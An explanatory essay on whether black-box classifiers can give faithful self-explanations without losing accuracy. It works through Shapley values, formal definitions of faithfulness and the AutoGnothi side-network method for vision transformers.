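# Can a black-box model be guaranteed to explain itself faithfully without losing accuracy?

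## Black-box models, explanations and the Shapley value

Some researchers claim that a black-box model can explain its own predictions with a theoretical guarantee of faithfulness and no loss of accuracy. The clearest example is *Gnothi Seauton* (2024). It presents AutoGnothi, a method that adds a small branch to an existing image or text classifier and trains the branch to explain the classifier's predictions.

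A black-box model is a trained model whose computation people cannot follow, even if they can read its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, one of the image classifiers in the AutoGnothi experiments has about 86 million weights, and nobody could work out from reading them why the network labelled a particular photograph as it did. A small decision tree is not a black box, because every branching point is a rule that a person can read.

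*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term "black box" to proprietary models, some of which might be easy to follow if their owners published them. Researchers also often call an explanation method "black-box" when it needs only query access, meaning that it uses a model's inputs and outputs but not its internals.

A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a method to a model trained without regard to explaining it. A self-explanation is one that the predicting system itself outputs with its prediction. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, draws the same distinction between "post-hoc" and "built-in" explanations. AutoGnothi has features of both. Its predictor comes from ordinary training, as in the post-hoc case, but the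 predictor and the added branch together output a prediction and an explanation in one run. An explanation of either kind is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what determined the output, and a convincing explanation need not be faithful.

### Why people expected a trade-off

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the common view that the most accurate models on large modern datasets are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them, which creates "a tension between accuracy and interpretability". To make a model easy to follow, its designer restricts its form, for example to a few rules or a sum with one term per feature. The best model of that form can fit the data no better than the best model from a larger family that includes all models of that form. *Gnothi Seauton* makes the same point about concept-based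 networks, which route each prediction through concepts that people have named in advance and typically lose some performance on the main task.

Rudin called the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. She criticised a chart that DARPA, the US defence research agency, used to depict the trade-off when it announced its explainable-AI programme. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from examining a model, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. She also cited COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

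Most of this evidence concerns structured data, where each column means something to a person. Rudin granted that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, and she claimed only that designers can build in "some forms" of interpretability there without losing accuracy. Her case is therefore weakest for images, and AutoGnothi was tested mainly on images.

Her other argument, which bears more directly on the claim, is that post-hoc explanations cannot be perfectly faithful. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Even a stand-in model that always matches the original's predictions can be unfaithful, because it may reach them from different features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest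 from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the data. A stand-in that uses race could imitate the predictions fairly well but would still misdescribe how the model makes them.

This argument is strong against explanations that are replacement models. It has less force against an explanation that answers a narrower question about a single prediction, because a correct answer to a narrow question does not have to reproduce the whole model. (Whether the narrow question is the one people care about is another matter.)

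*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the policy Rudin drew from her argument, that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Later evidence on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is mixed, at least for language. Lyu and colleagues cite several studies in which a more interpretable model lost accuracy on its task, and others in which explanations improved performance, particularly where training data were scarce. AutoGnothi is an attempt to avoid the trade-off by leaving the accurate model unchanged and adding the explanation alongside it.

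### Attribution, masking and the value function

The explanations discussed here are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The features might be the columns of a table or the words of a review. For a vision transformer, the type of image classifier that AutoGnothi mostly explains, the features are square patches of the image, typically 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels in a 14 by 14 grid.

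A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so a feature's contribution can be measured as its coefficient times its value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that using this measure means choosing to compare the feature with zero, which may have no particular meaning. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender, and the person is male. Gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code male as 0, but −10 if they code male as 1, even though the two versions of the model give exactly the same predictions.

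A deep network has no single coefficient per feature to read off. The usual substitute is to mask some of the features and see what the model predicts without them. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the hidden features need replacement values. These can be a fixed baseline, such as grey pixels or the average value, or they can be drawn from other examples in the data and the resulting predictions averaged. The draw can either ignore the visible features or take account of them. Vision transformers allow a simpler method, which *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) adopted. These networks process each patch of an image using information from the other patches, through a mechanism called attention, so hidden patches can be left out by blocking attention to them. However, an ordinary classifier is not trained on partial images,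 and its outputs on them may be erratic. Covert and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce the classifier's full-image predictions from partial images.

Each method produces a value function, which takes a set S of visible features and returns a number v(S), the model's output when only those features are visible. A trained model does not come with a value function, so someone has to choose one, and the attributions depend on that choice as well as on the model.

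### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method, later applied to neural networks, for dividing a total among the people who jointly produced it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company whose profit on any day depends on which employees come to work. Given the profit for every possible group of employees, the problem is to decide how much of the total to credit to each one. The difference an employee makes to the profit depends on who else is there, so Shapley's method averages that difference over all the groups the employee could join.

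With features in place of employees, and d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features and |S| is the number of features in S. The square bracket holds the marginal contribution: how much the output changes when feature i joins the features already visible. The fraction is a weight, and it has a concrete meaning. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order; the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before feature i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a feature adds at the moment of its appearance, over all orders in which the features could appear.

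Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph shows a dog, and the photograph has only two features, its left half (feature 1) and its right half (feature 2). With both halves hidden, the model gives a probability of 0.5 that the photograph shows a dog, so v(none) = 0.5. Similarly, v(1) = 0.7 with only the left half visible, v(2) = 0.6 with only the right half visible, and v(both) = 0.9 with both visible. The halves can be revealed in two orders, and the formula gives each order a weight of one half.

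| Order | Left half adds | Right half adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, then right | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Right, then left | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two values sum to 0.4, which is the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A simpler method, hiding one half of the picture at a time, would have credited the left half with 0.3 and the right half with 0.2, for a total of 0.5, which is more than the rise.

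The exact sum is an instance of the first of four axioms that the Shapley value satisfies. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output with everything visible and the output with everything hidden. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that always add the same amount, whatever else is visible. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Linearity concerns combinations: if a system averages the outputs of two models, each feature's attribution for the system must be the average of its attributions for the two models. (Textbooks differ in how they count. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists only three axioms, because its version of efficiency already covers dummies.)

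The axioms are important in this field because Shapley proved that, for a given value function, only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the dog photograph is small enough to work through as an example. We first subtract the starting 0.5, so that the hidden picture has value zero. We then split what remains into blocks, each of which adds its value only when every feature in a certain group is visible. Here the blocks are 0.2 for the left half, 0.1 for the right half, and 0.1 that appears only when both are visible. Under the dummy axiom, features outside a block's group get none of its value. Symmetry and efficiency together require the features inside the group to share it equally. Linearity lets us add up the blocks, so the left half gets 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the right half gets 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15,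 as before. Any value function splits into such blocks in exactly one way, so the axioms always determine a single attribution.

The Shapley axioms determine the Shapley values uniquely only once the value function v is fixed. They don't specify whether to hide an image patch with grey pixels or by blocking attention, so two people who choose differently can both compute correct Shapley values that disagree.

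### The cost of exact values

The formula requires the value of every subset of features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Two features require four evaluations of the model, as in the example, and twenty require about a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty features. For a vision transformer with 196 patches, explaining one photograph would take about 10^59 evaluations. Some models, such as ensembles of decision trees, have a structure that allows a fast, exact algorithm, but nobody has one for large neural networks in general.

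Sampling helps up to a point. One can draw random orders of the features, record what each feature adds, and average the results. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee, instead samples subsets of features, runs the model on each, and fits the additive formula that best matches the outputs. For vision transformers, Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge on an explanation of a single prediction.

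This makes it appealing to train an explainer, a network that learns to output the attributions directly. Covert and colleagues trained one that estimates the values for all the patches of a picture in a single run. The heavy work happens once, during training, and each later explanation takes about as much computation as a prediction. AutoGnothi does the same with a much smaller explainer. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that their explainer, like any approximation algorithm, cannot guarantee exact Shapley values. The four axioms are only sure to hold for the exact values, so any guarantee for a trained explainer has to specify how far its estimates may be from those values.

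### Insertion and deletion scores

Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a real photograph, so researchers mostly judge an attribution by altering the image according to it and measuring how the model's output changes. The two most common measures come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). To compute the deletion score, researchers remove pixels from the image, starting with those the attribution ranks as most important, and plot the model's confidence in the class. The score is the area under this curve. Lower is better, because confidence falls early if the attribution has found the pixels that matter. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve when pixels are added to an empty canvas in the same order, so higher is better.

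Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to evaluate attributions without relying on human judgement. Earlier evaluations usually checked whether an attribution highlighted the object that a person had outlined. But a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and this check would penalise an attribution that correctly highlighted the road.

The difficulty of masking affects these scores too, though. Pixels added to a plain canvas can form a shape of their own, such as an oval that the classifier may report as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the picture. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. Insertion and deletion scores from different papers are comparable only if pixels were hidden in the same way.

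Both scores also depend only on the ranking of the features. In the dog photograph, revealing the left half first takes the confidence from 0.5 through 0.7 to 0.9, and the area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.70. Revealing the right half first gives 0.65. For deletion, removing the left half first gives 0.65 and removing the right half first gives 0.70. The ranking implied by the Shapley values, with the left half first, therefore scores better on both measures. It would score the same if an explainer had reported 0.39 for the left half and 0.01 for the right, instead of 0.25 and 0.15.

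## What a guarantee of faithful self-explanation would have to say

Whether *Gnothi Seauton* is right about AutoGnothi depends on what "faithful", "self-explanation" and "no loss of accuracy" mean, and researchers use each term in several senses. "Faithful", for example, has several formal definitions, and an explanation can satisfy one and fail another.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Many earlier papers had conflated the two.

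Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference between faithful and convincing explanations with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. A list of the features people say they would rely on themselves would be convincing but would have nothing to do with the model. A text generator trained on human-written explanations is close to the second case, because nothing in its training ties what it writes to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about cases where someone acts on the explanation, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the reasons for it.

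Human judges therefore can't score faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model had reached its output would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people do their jobs without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the explanations look worse when the model is wrong, but the highlighted text would have played no part in the prediction.

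Jacovi and Goldberg did not offer a formal definition of faithfulness, and four years later Lyu and colleagues found that the field still had no agreed one. One difficulty is deciding what counts as the way a model arrived at its output. Some tests are based on the assumption that two models with the same output on every input must reason in the same way, so a faithful method has to explain them identically. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption because different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list by different steps. The formal definitions below leave out the steps and cover only how the output depends on the input, so a guarantee based on any of them applies to the model's behaviour but not its internal computation.

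Jacovi and Goldberg also called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", for much the same reason that Rudin gave. They asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is, rather than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposed two such measures. A classifier f gives each input x a label f(x), an explainer e gives x an explanation e(x), and a distribution μ describes which inputs occur in practice. In their example, f labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra".

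Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same label:

$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\bigr]$$

Sufficiency is the probability that another input has the same label if the explanation is true of it, whether or not the explainer gave that explanation:

$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x)\text{ is true of }x'\bigr]$$

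An explainer might mention only the baobab tree in a photograph that also contains a zebra. That photograph counts toward the sufficiency of "contains a zebra" but not toward its consistency. Averaging either measure over μ gives a score for the whole explainer.

Consistency alone is a weak requirement. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe a set of reviews that all contain a comma and a full stop. An explainer highlights the comma in every review the classifier labels positive and the full stop in every review it labels negative. The explanation always matches the label, so consistency is perfect. But every review contains a comma, so the sufficiency of "contains a comma" is only the share of reviews the classifier labels positive.

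Dasgupta and colleagues showed that exact Shapley values are perfectly consistent. By the efficiency axiom, the values add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical values must have the same output. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on nearby inputs, is not perfectly consistent. When Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to a classifier that outputs 1 if two numbers have the same sign, it gave the same explanation to two inputs with opposite labels. They did not assess either method for sufficiency, because it is unclear which other inputs a list of attributions is supposed to apply to. AutoGnothi has the same problem.

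To estimate consistency, one draws n inputs from μ. For each of them, one finds the other inputs in the sample with the same explanation and computes the fraction that share its label, or enters zero if there are no others. The estimate is the average of these numbers. The procedure for sufficiency is the same, except that one looks for inputs of which the explanation is true. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

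$$\frac{4}{n}+\Bigl(\sum_{\pi}p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)\,q(\pi)}\Bigr)^{2}$$

where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive explanation π, and q(π) is the share that count as matches for it. The 4/n covers sampling noise. The squared sum covers explanations so rare that the sample may contain no second match for them. If the explainer has K different explanations, K × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε) inputs are enough to bring the mean squared error down to ε.

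This bound is very conservative. Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as their own explainers, so the true consistency and sufficiency were both 1. With 2,048 possible explanations, they needed 4,300 inputs to reach an estimate of 0.9, a squared error of 0.01. The formula gives about 14 million inputs for that error. The number of inputs required does grow with K, though, since smaller trees needed far fewer.

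The method fails when explanations rarely repeat. One explainer in their experiments highlighted every word of a film review. Its true consistency and sufficiency were both 1, but no two reviews were identical, so both estimates were 0. Exact Shapley values had an estimated consistency of 0.02 on a dataset about people's incomes, and 0.95 after the researchers cut the values to one decimal place. AutoGnothi's explanation of a photograph has a separate number for each patch, so no two photographs are likely to have the same explanation without similar rounding.

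Dasgupta and colleagues also proved that no other estimator could solve this problem in general. With infinitely many inputs, half with each label, an explainer that gives every input a unique explanation has a consistency of 1. A second explainer pairs up inputs with opposite labels and gives each pair its own shared explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite sample will almost certainly contain no complete pair, and without one the two explainers look the same.

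### Sufficient reasons

A stricter definition replaces the probability with a certainty. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of the input's features that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that no smaller part of the set would guarantee it. (The same concept appears in the literature as a "PI-explanation", the older name according to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), and as an "abductive explanation".)

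*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that rejects a university applicant. One sufficient reason is that she failed both the essay and the interview. Another is that she failed the interview, had a medium grade average and scored below 1450 on the SAT. Either set of facts would have led to rejection, whatever the rest of her application contained.

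Darwiche and Hirth proved that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and that two inputs that share a sufficient reason must receive the same decision. The definition has no distribution μ and covers every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur, so it may require more features than sufficiency on realistic data does. Finding a sufficient reason is also NP-hard in general, according to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023).

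A sufficient reason can be too large to be informative. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) includes a classifier that outputs 1 when its two features are both present or both absent, and the only sufficient reason for that output is the entire input. For images with a fixed number of patches, a sufficient reason always exists because the whole image guarantees the prediction, but every sufficient reason might include most of the image.

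For text, even the whole input may not be enough. Weinbauer and colleagues studied explanations that consist of a passage from the text and must also hold for any longer text containing that passage. The one-word review "great" is positive, but "not great" also contains it and is negative. They found such conflicts in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and film reviews. In the film reviews, 21% of the texts had a conflict, partly because the dataset includes phrases cut from longer sentences.

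### Distance from a target

Another approach is to choose some quantity as the correct explanation and measure how far the explainer's output is from it. *Gnothi Seauton* does this with the Shapley value. The error is the Euclidean distance ‖φ̂(x) − φ(x)‖ between the explainer's values φ̂(x) and the exact Shapley values φ(x) for an input x.

This definition suits a trained explainer because training can reduce the distance directly. However, it makes the explanation only as good as the target. Even if an explainer reproduces the Shapley values with zero error, someone still has to argue that those values describe what determined the output.

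### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what an explanation is for. If it reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer to predict the model's decisions on similar inputs. In their test, a language model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then sees a slightly different patient and guesses what the first model will answer. It guesses once with the explanation and once without. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

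$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where each Acc is the predictor's accuracy. A score of 1 means that the explanation removed all the predictor's errors, 0 means that it gave no help, and a negative score means that it misled the predictor. (All 18 models in the study had positive average scores.)

In tests of this kind, an explanation can raise the predictor's accuracy just by giving away the model's answer, a known weakness that Lyu and colleagues call label leakage. Mayne and colleagues show the predictor the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that repeats it doesn't improve accuracy.

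The score also depends on which similar inputs the testers choose. Changing only one feature at a time won't test whether the explanation captures how features combine. If the new input is too different, the test may measure something other than the explanation's faithfulness. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor also needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give. Mayne and colleagues therefore used real records from existing datasets that differed from the original in at most two features.

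### One classifier, several verdicts

Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income or a guarantor. The four kinds of applicant are equally common. The table gives two explainers' explanations and the exact Shapley values. For the Shapley values, an approval counts as 1, and a hidden feature is replaced by the average over its two possible values.

| Applicant has | Decision | Explainer A | Explainer B | Shapley values (income, guarantor) |
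| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income and guarantor | Approve | "has a guarantor" | "has an income" | 0.125, 0.125 |
| Income only | Approve | "has no guarantor" | "has an income" | 0.375, −0.125 |
| Guarantor only | Approve | "has a guarantor" | "has a guarantor" | −0.125, 0.375 |
| Neither | Reject | "has no income" | "has neither" | −0.375, −0.375 |

Explainer A is perfectly consistent, because applicants who get the same explanation always get the same decision. But it explains one approval by the lack of a guarantor, which counts against the applicant. This problem shows up in the explanation's sufficiency, which is only 0.5 because the bank approves half of the applicants with no guarantor. The explanation "has no income" also has a sufficiency of 0.5, and the average over all four applicants is 0.75.

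Explainer B always gives a sufficient reason, so its consistency and sufficiency are both 1. It still fails the other two tests on the applicant with both an income and a guarantor. Its explanation, "has an income", read as an attribution, assigns all of the available 0.25 to the income and none to the guarantor, whereas the Shapley values split it equally. The distance between the two attributions is about 0.18.

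In the prediction test, an observer who knows only that this applicant was approved might guess that the other three will be too, and would be right about two of them. If the observer also reads "has an income" and assumes that income alone decides the outcome, they will predict approval for the applicant with only an income and rejection for the other two. They will be wrong about the applicant with only a guarantor, so they still get two of the three right and the NSG is 0. An explanation that gave the full rule, that either an income or a guarantor is enough, would score 1.

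### What a guarantee must specify

A guarantee of faithfulness has to define "faithful" as a specific, provable property of the explanation, such as "close to the Shapley values for this value function" or "always a sufficient reason".

The guarantee also needs a measure of error that suits the use. For the dog photograph discussed earlier, the Shapley values were 0.25 for the left half and 0.15 for the right. A Euclidean error of slightly more than 0.07 can reverse their order. Someone who only wants to know which half mattered more would need a tighter bound, or a guarantee about the ranking itself.

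A guarantee must also specify whether it holds for each input or only on average. An average error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.5 on one photograph in fifty, and the user can't tell which one. The theorem about AutoGnothi's explainer bounds an average. The NSG is also an average, and Mayne and colleagues caution that it may not be enough for safety-critical uses that need a worst-case guarantee.

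An average also depends on the inputs that go into it, so a guarantee that holds for the test data may not hold where people use the model. Dasgupta and colleagues divided a dataset into two populations with different proportions of high earners and compared four explainers on each. Anchors, which explains a prediction with a simple rule, was the most consistent in one population, and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, was the most consistent in the other. They remark that an explanation of an animal classifier could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

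The assumptions behind a guarantee matter as much as its conclusion. For example, AutoGnothi's explainer learns from a surrogate's outputs on partly hidden images. A bound on how far the explainer's estimates are from the surrogate's Shapley values applies to the original model only to the extent that the surrogate imitates it.

Finally, a guarantee should state whether anyone can check it, and with what access. A single counterexample refutes the claim that certain features guarantee a decision, and anyone who can query the model can look for one. Outsiders can also check consistency and sufficiency, provided that explanations repeat often enough. An explanation's distance from exact Shapley values is harder to check, because computing those values for a real photograph is infeasible. A user has to rely on the proof or on a sampling estimate.

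### Three meanings of "self"

An explanation might count as a self-explanation because the same run of the network (a forward pass) produces both the explanation and the prediction. It might instead count because the explainer uses the predictor's internal features as well as its inputs and outputs. In the strongest sense, the explanation is a step in computing the prediction.

AutoGnothi's explaining branch reads features from the predictor but sends nothing back, and the predictor's weights are frozen, so deleting the branch would not change any prediction. The system produces explanations in the same forward pass as its predictions and from the predictor's own features, but it doesn't use the explanations to make the predictions.

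Deleting the branch doesn't show that its explanations were unfaithful. A program outside the network that computed exact Shapley values, one query at a time, would be perfectly accurate by that standard without being part of the model. But the thought experiment does show that faithfulness has to come from something other than the architecture, because the predictions also wouldn't change if the branch were replaced with one that read the same features and output random numbers. Running in the same pass only affects efficiency, and two unrelated networks packaged together could also run in one pass.

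Access to internal features could make accurate explanations easier to learn, but Lyu and colleagues stress that a model may encode information it doesn't use. They cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical tense and number although neither was relevant to the task. An explainer that reads such features could report information the network encoded about the input and miss what determined the prediction.

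Even the strongest sense of "self" does not guarantee an informative explanation. Suppose a system first highlights either the comma or the full stop in a review, then computes its label from the highlighted mark. The prediction depends on this explanation, but a reader would learn nothing from it about what made the review positive. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other. Their example is attention weights, which are part of a network's computation. Many researchers took them as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

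### Three meanings of "no loss"

The strongest version of "no loss of accuracy" is that the model with explanations gives the same output as the original on every input. A weaker version is that both have the same expected error, meaning their error rate over all the inputs they could receive. The weakest, and the easiest to test, is that their scores on a benchmark differ by no more than chance would explain.

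Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs have the same expected error, but they can disagree on up to 10% of inputs if they make different mistakes. A loan applicant could therefore go from approved to rejected even though the expected error stayed the same. Such changes are a problem for the explanation too. *Gnothi Seauton* compares full retraining to the ship of Theseus, whose planks were all replaced over time, because nobody can be sure afterwards that the explanation is still about the same model.

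Equal benchmark scores are limited evidence that accuracy is unchanged. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% will usually score between about 93.6% and 96.4% on 1,000 test images, depending on which images are in the test, so a real loss of one percentage point could easily go unnoticed. Larger losses show up, such as the 4.0% drop that *Gnothi Seauton* reports for a version trained to predict and explain at once.

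AutoGnothi meets the strongest standard without needing a benchmark, since the frozen predictor gives identical outputs with or without the explanation branch. But the outputs are identical because nothing in the explanation can affect the prediction. A system that computed its predictions from its explanations would need evidence that it had kept its accuracy.

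## A frozen predictor with a trained explaining branch

AutoGnothi is a version of ViT Shapley, Covert and colleagues' method for vision transformers, that needs less storage and computation. ViT Shapley takes a trained classifier and builds two more networks of about the same size. The first, the surrogate, is a copy of the classifier trained further on partly hidden images. The second, the explainer, is a copy of the surrogate with extra layers that output a number for every patch and class. ViT Shapley never changes the original classifier, so it doesn't affect accuracy either. However, anyone who wants both a prediction and an explanation has to store and run two full networks. AutoGnothi replaces the surrogate and the explainer with small branches that reuse the classifier's own features.

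### The side network

A vision transformer processes an image in a stack of blocks. In ViT-base, the classifier with about 86 million weights, each block outputs 768 numbers for every patch, computed partly from the other patches. AutoGnothi freezes this stack, called the backbone, and adds a narrower side stack with the same number of blocks. After each backbone block, a small trainable layer compresses its output by a factor r and passes it to the side block at the same level.

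*Gnothi Seauton* used r = 8 for ImageNette (photographs in ten classes) and Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog), which leaves 96 numbers per patch. It used r = 4 for MURA, a set of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, and for Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. (The published equation feeds each side block only the backbone's features. Read literally, this would make every side block except the last one useless, so the equation presumably omits a connection from each side block to the next.)

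Training calculates how each weight should change by working backwards from the error. Since the backbone's weights stay fixed, this calculation only has to cover the side network, which saves most of the memory training would otherwise need.

### Stage one: the surrogate

The surrogate supplies the value function. Each training step picks how many patches to hide, with every number equally likely, then picks the patches at random and blocks attention to them. The loss compares the frozen classifier's output on the whole image, f(x), with the surrogate's output on the visible part, x_S:

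$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{surr}}(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g_\beta(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here g is the surrogate, β stands for its trainable weights, and D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same.

Given the whole dog photograph discussed earlier, the classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9. If the surrogate gives 0.7 from the left half alone, the divergence is about 0.12, and training on this photograph pushes the surrogate's output up towards 0.9. But the classifier may give a much lower probability to some other photographs with the same left half. Covert and colleagues proved that the loss is lowest when the surrogate outputs the average of the classifier's full-image predictions over all the images that share the visible patches. So if a perfect surrogate outputs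 0.7, the classifier's average probability of "dog" across photographs with this left half is 0.7.

They also tested whether the extra training on partial images was necessary. An ordinary classifier's predictions stayed close to its full-image predictions when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but drifted as more were removed. This drift matters because Shapley values depend on subsets of patches of every size, including nearly empty ones. The extra training largely corrected it.

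### Stage two: the explainer

The explainer starts from the surrogate's weights, with a new set of output layers. Nobody has to compute a correct Shapley value for it to learn from. Each training step reveals a random set of patches and compares two numbers. One is how much those patches raise the surrogate's output above its output for a fully hidden image. The other is the sum of the attributions that the explainer gave to the same patches. The loss is the average squared difference:

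$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y,S}\Bigl[\Bigl(g_\beta(x_S)_y-g_\beta(x_\varnothing)_y-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_{\theta,i}(x,y)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where y is the class to explain, x_∅ is the fully hidden image and φ_θ,i is the explainer's attribution for patch i.

This works because the exact Shapley values minimise the loss, provided that the attributions add up to the total required by the efficiency axiom and the subsets are drawn from a distribution called the Shapley kernel. Under this distribution, the probability of revealing k of the d patches is proportional to 1/(k(d − k)), so training concentrates on images with almost all patches hidden or almost all visible. With 196 patches, a single visible patch comes up about 49 times as often as 98 visible patches.

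The dog photograph shows why the loss is smallest at the Shapley values. The only partial views are the left half, which adds 0.2 to the output, and the right half, which adds 0.1. Attributions of 0.2 and 0.1 would fit these views perfectly, but they sum to 0.3 and the total has to be 0.4. Splitting the missing 0.1 equally adds the least loss and gives 0.25 and 0.15, the Shapley values calculated earlier. Each differs from its view's effect by 0.05, so even a perfect explainer has a loss of 0.0025.

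### Making the attributions add up

A neural network's raw outputs will not sum to the required total by themselves. AutoGnothi therefore uses the same correction as ViT Shapley, which works out the shortfall and shares it equally among the patches:

$$\phi_i\;\leftarrow\;\phi_i+\frac{1}{d}\Bigl[g_\beta(x)_y-g_\beta(x_\varnothing)_y-\sum_{j}\phi_j\Bigr]$$

Suppose the explainer outputs 0.30 for the left half of the dog photograph and 0.02 for the right. These sum to 0.32, which is 0.08 less than the 0.4 the efficiency axiom requires, so the correction adds 0.04 to each half. The corrected values, 0.34 and 0.06, have the required total but are still far from 0.25 and 0.15. Random numbers corrected the same way would also satisfy the axiom, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual attributions are right.

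The attributions' total also depends on the surrogate's output rather than the predictor's. If the predictor gives a photograph a score of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.95, the attributions account for the 0.95.

### The cost of an explanation

The finished system passes each image through the backbone once. The original output head produces the prediction, and the side network turns the backbone's features into attributions during the same pass. The table compares the resource use that *Gnothi Seauton* reports for ViT-base on ImageNette.

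| | ViT Shapley | AutoGnothi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights trained for the surrogate | 85.8 million | 2.2 million |
| Weights trained for the explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Memory to train the explainer, one image at a time | 1,600 MB | 367 MB |
| Weights needed to predict and explain | 190.5 million | 88.2 million |
| Arithmetic operations per image | 74.9 billion | 34.7 billion |
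| Time per image | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms |

The time saved is smaller for some other models, at 22% for the smallest vision transformer and 29% for the Yelp classifier. The figure of 88.2 million weights seems to leave out the surrogate, since it almost exactly equals the sum of the backbone and the explainer. The correction requires the surrogate's output on the whole image, but including the surrogate would add only about 2 million weights.

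These savings are AutoGnothi's advance over ViT Shapley, since both methods leave the predictor's accuracy unchanged and train their explainers with the same loss.

### Why the predictions stay the same

Because the side network sends nothing back to the frozen backbone, the predictions stay the same however good or bad the explanations are. AutoGnothi's developers tried side networks of five widths, from r = 2 to r = 32, and the explanation scores varied considerably. The classifier's accuracy was 99.44% throughout, because it was the same classifier. (They suggest that the widest side network "interfered with the shared features of the predictor", which cannot be literally true if the predictor was frozen.)

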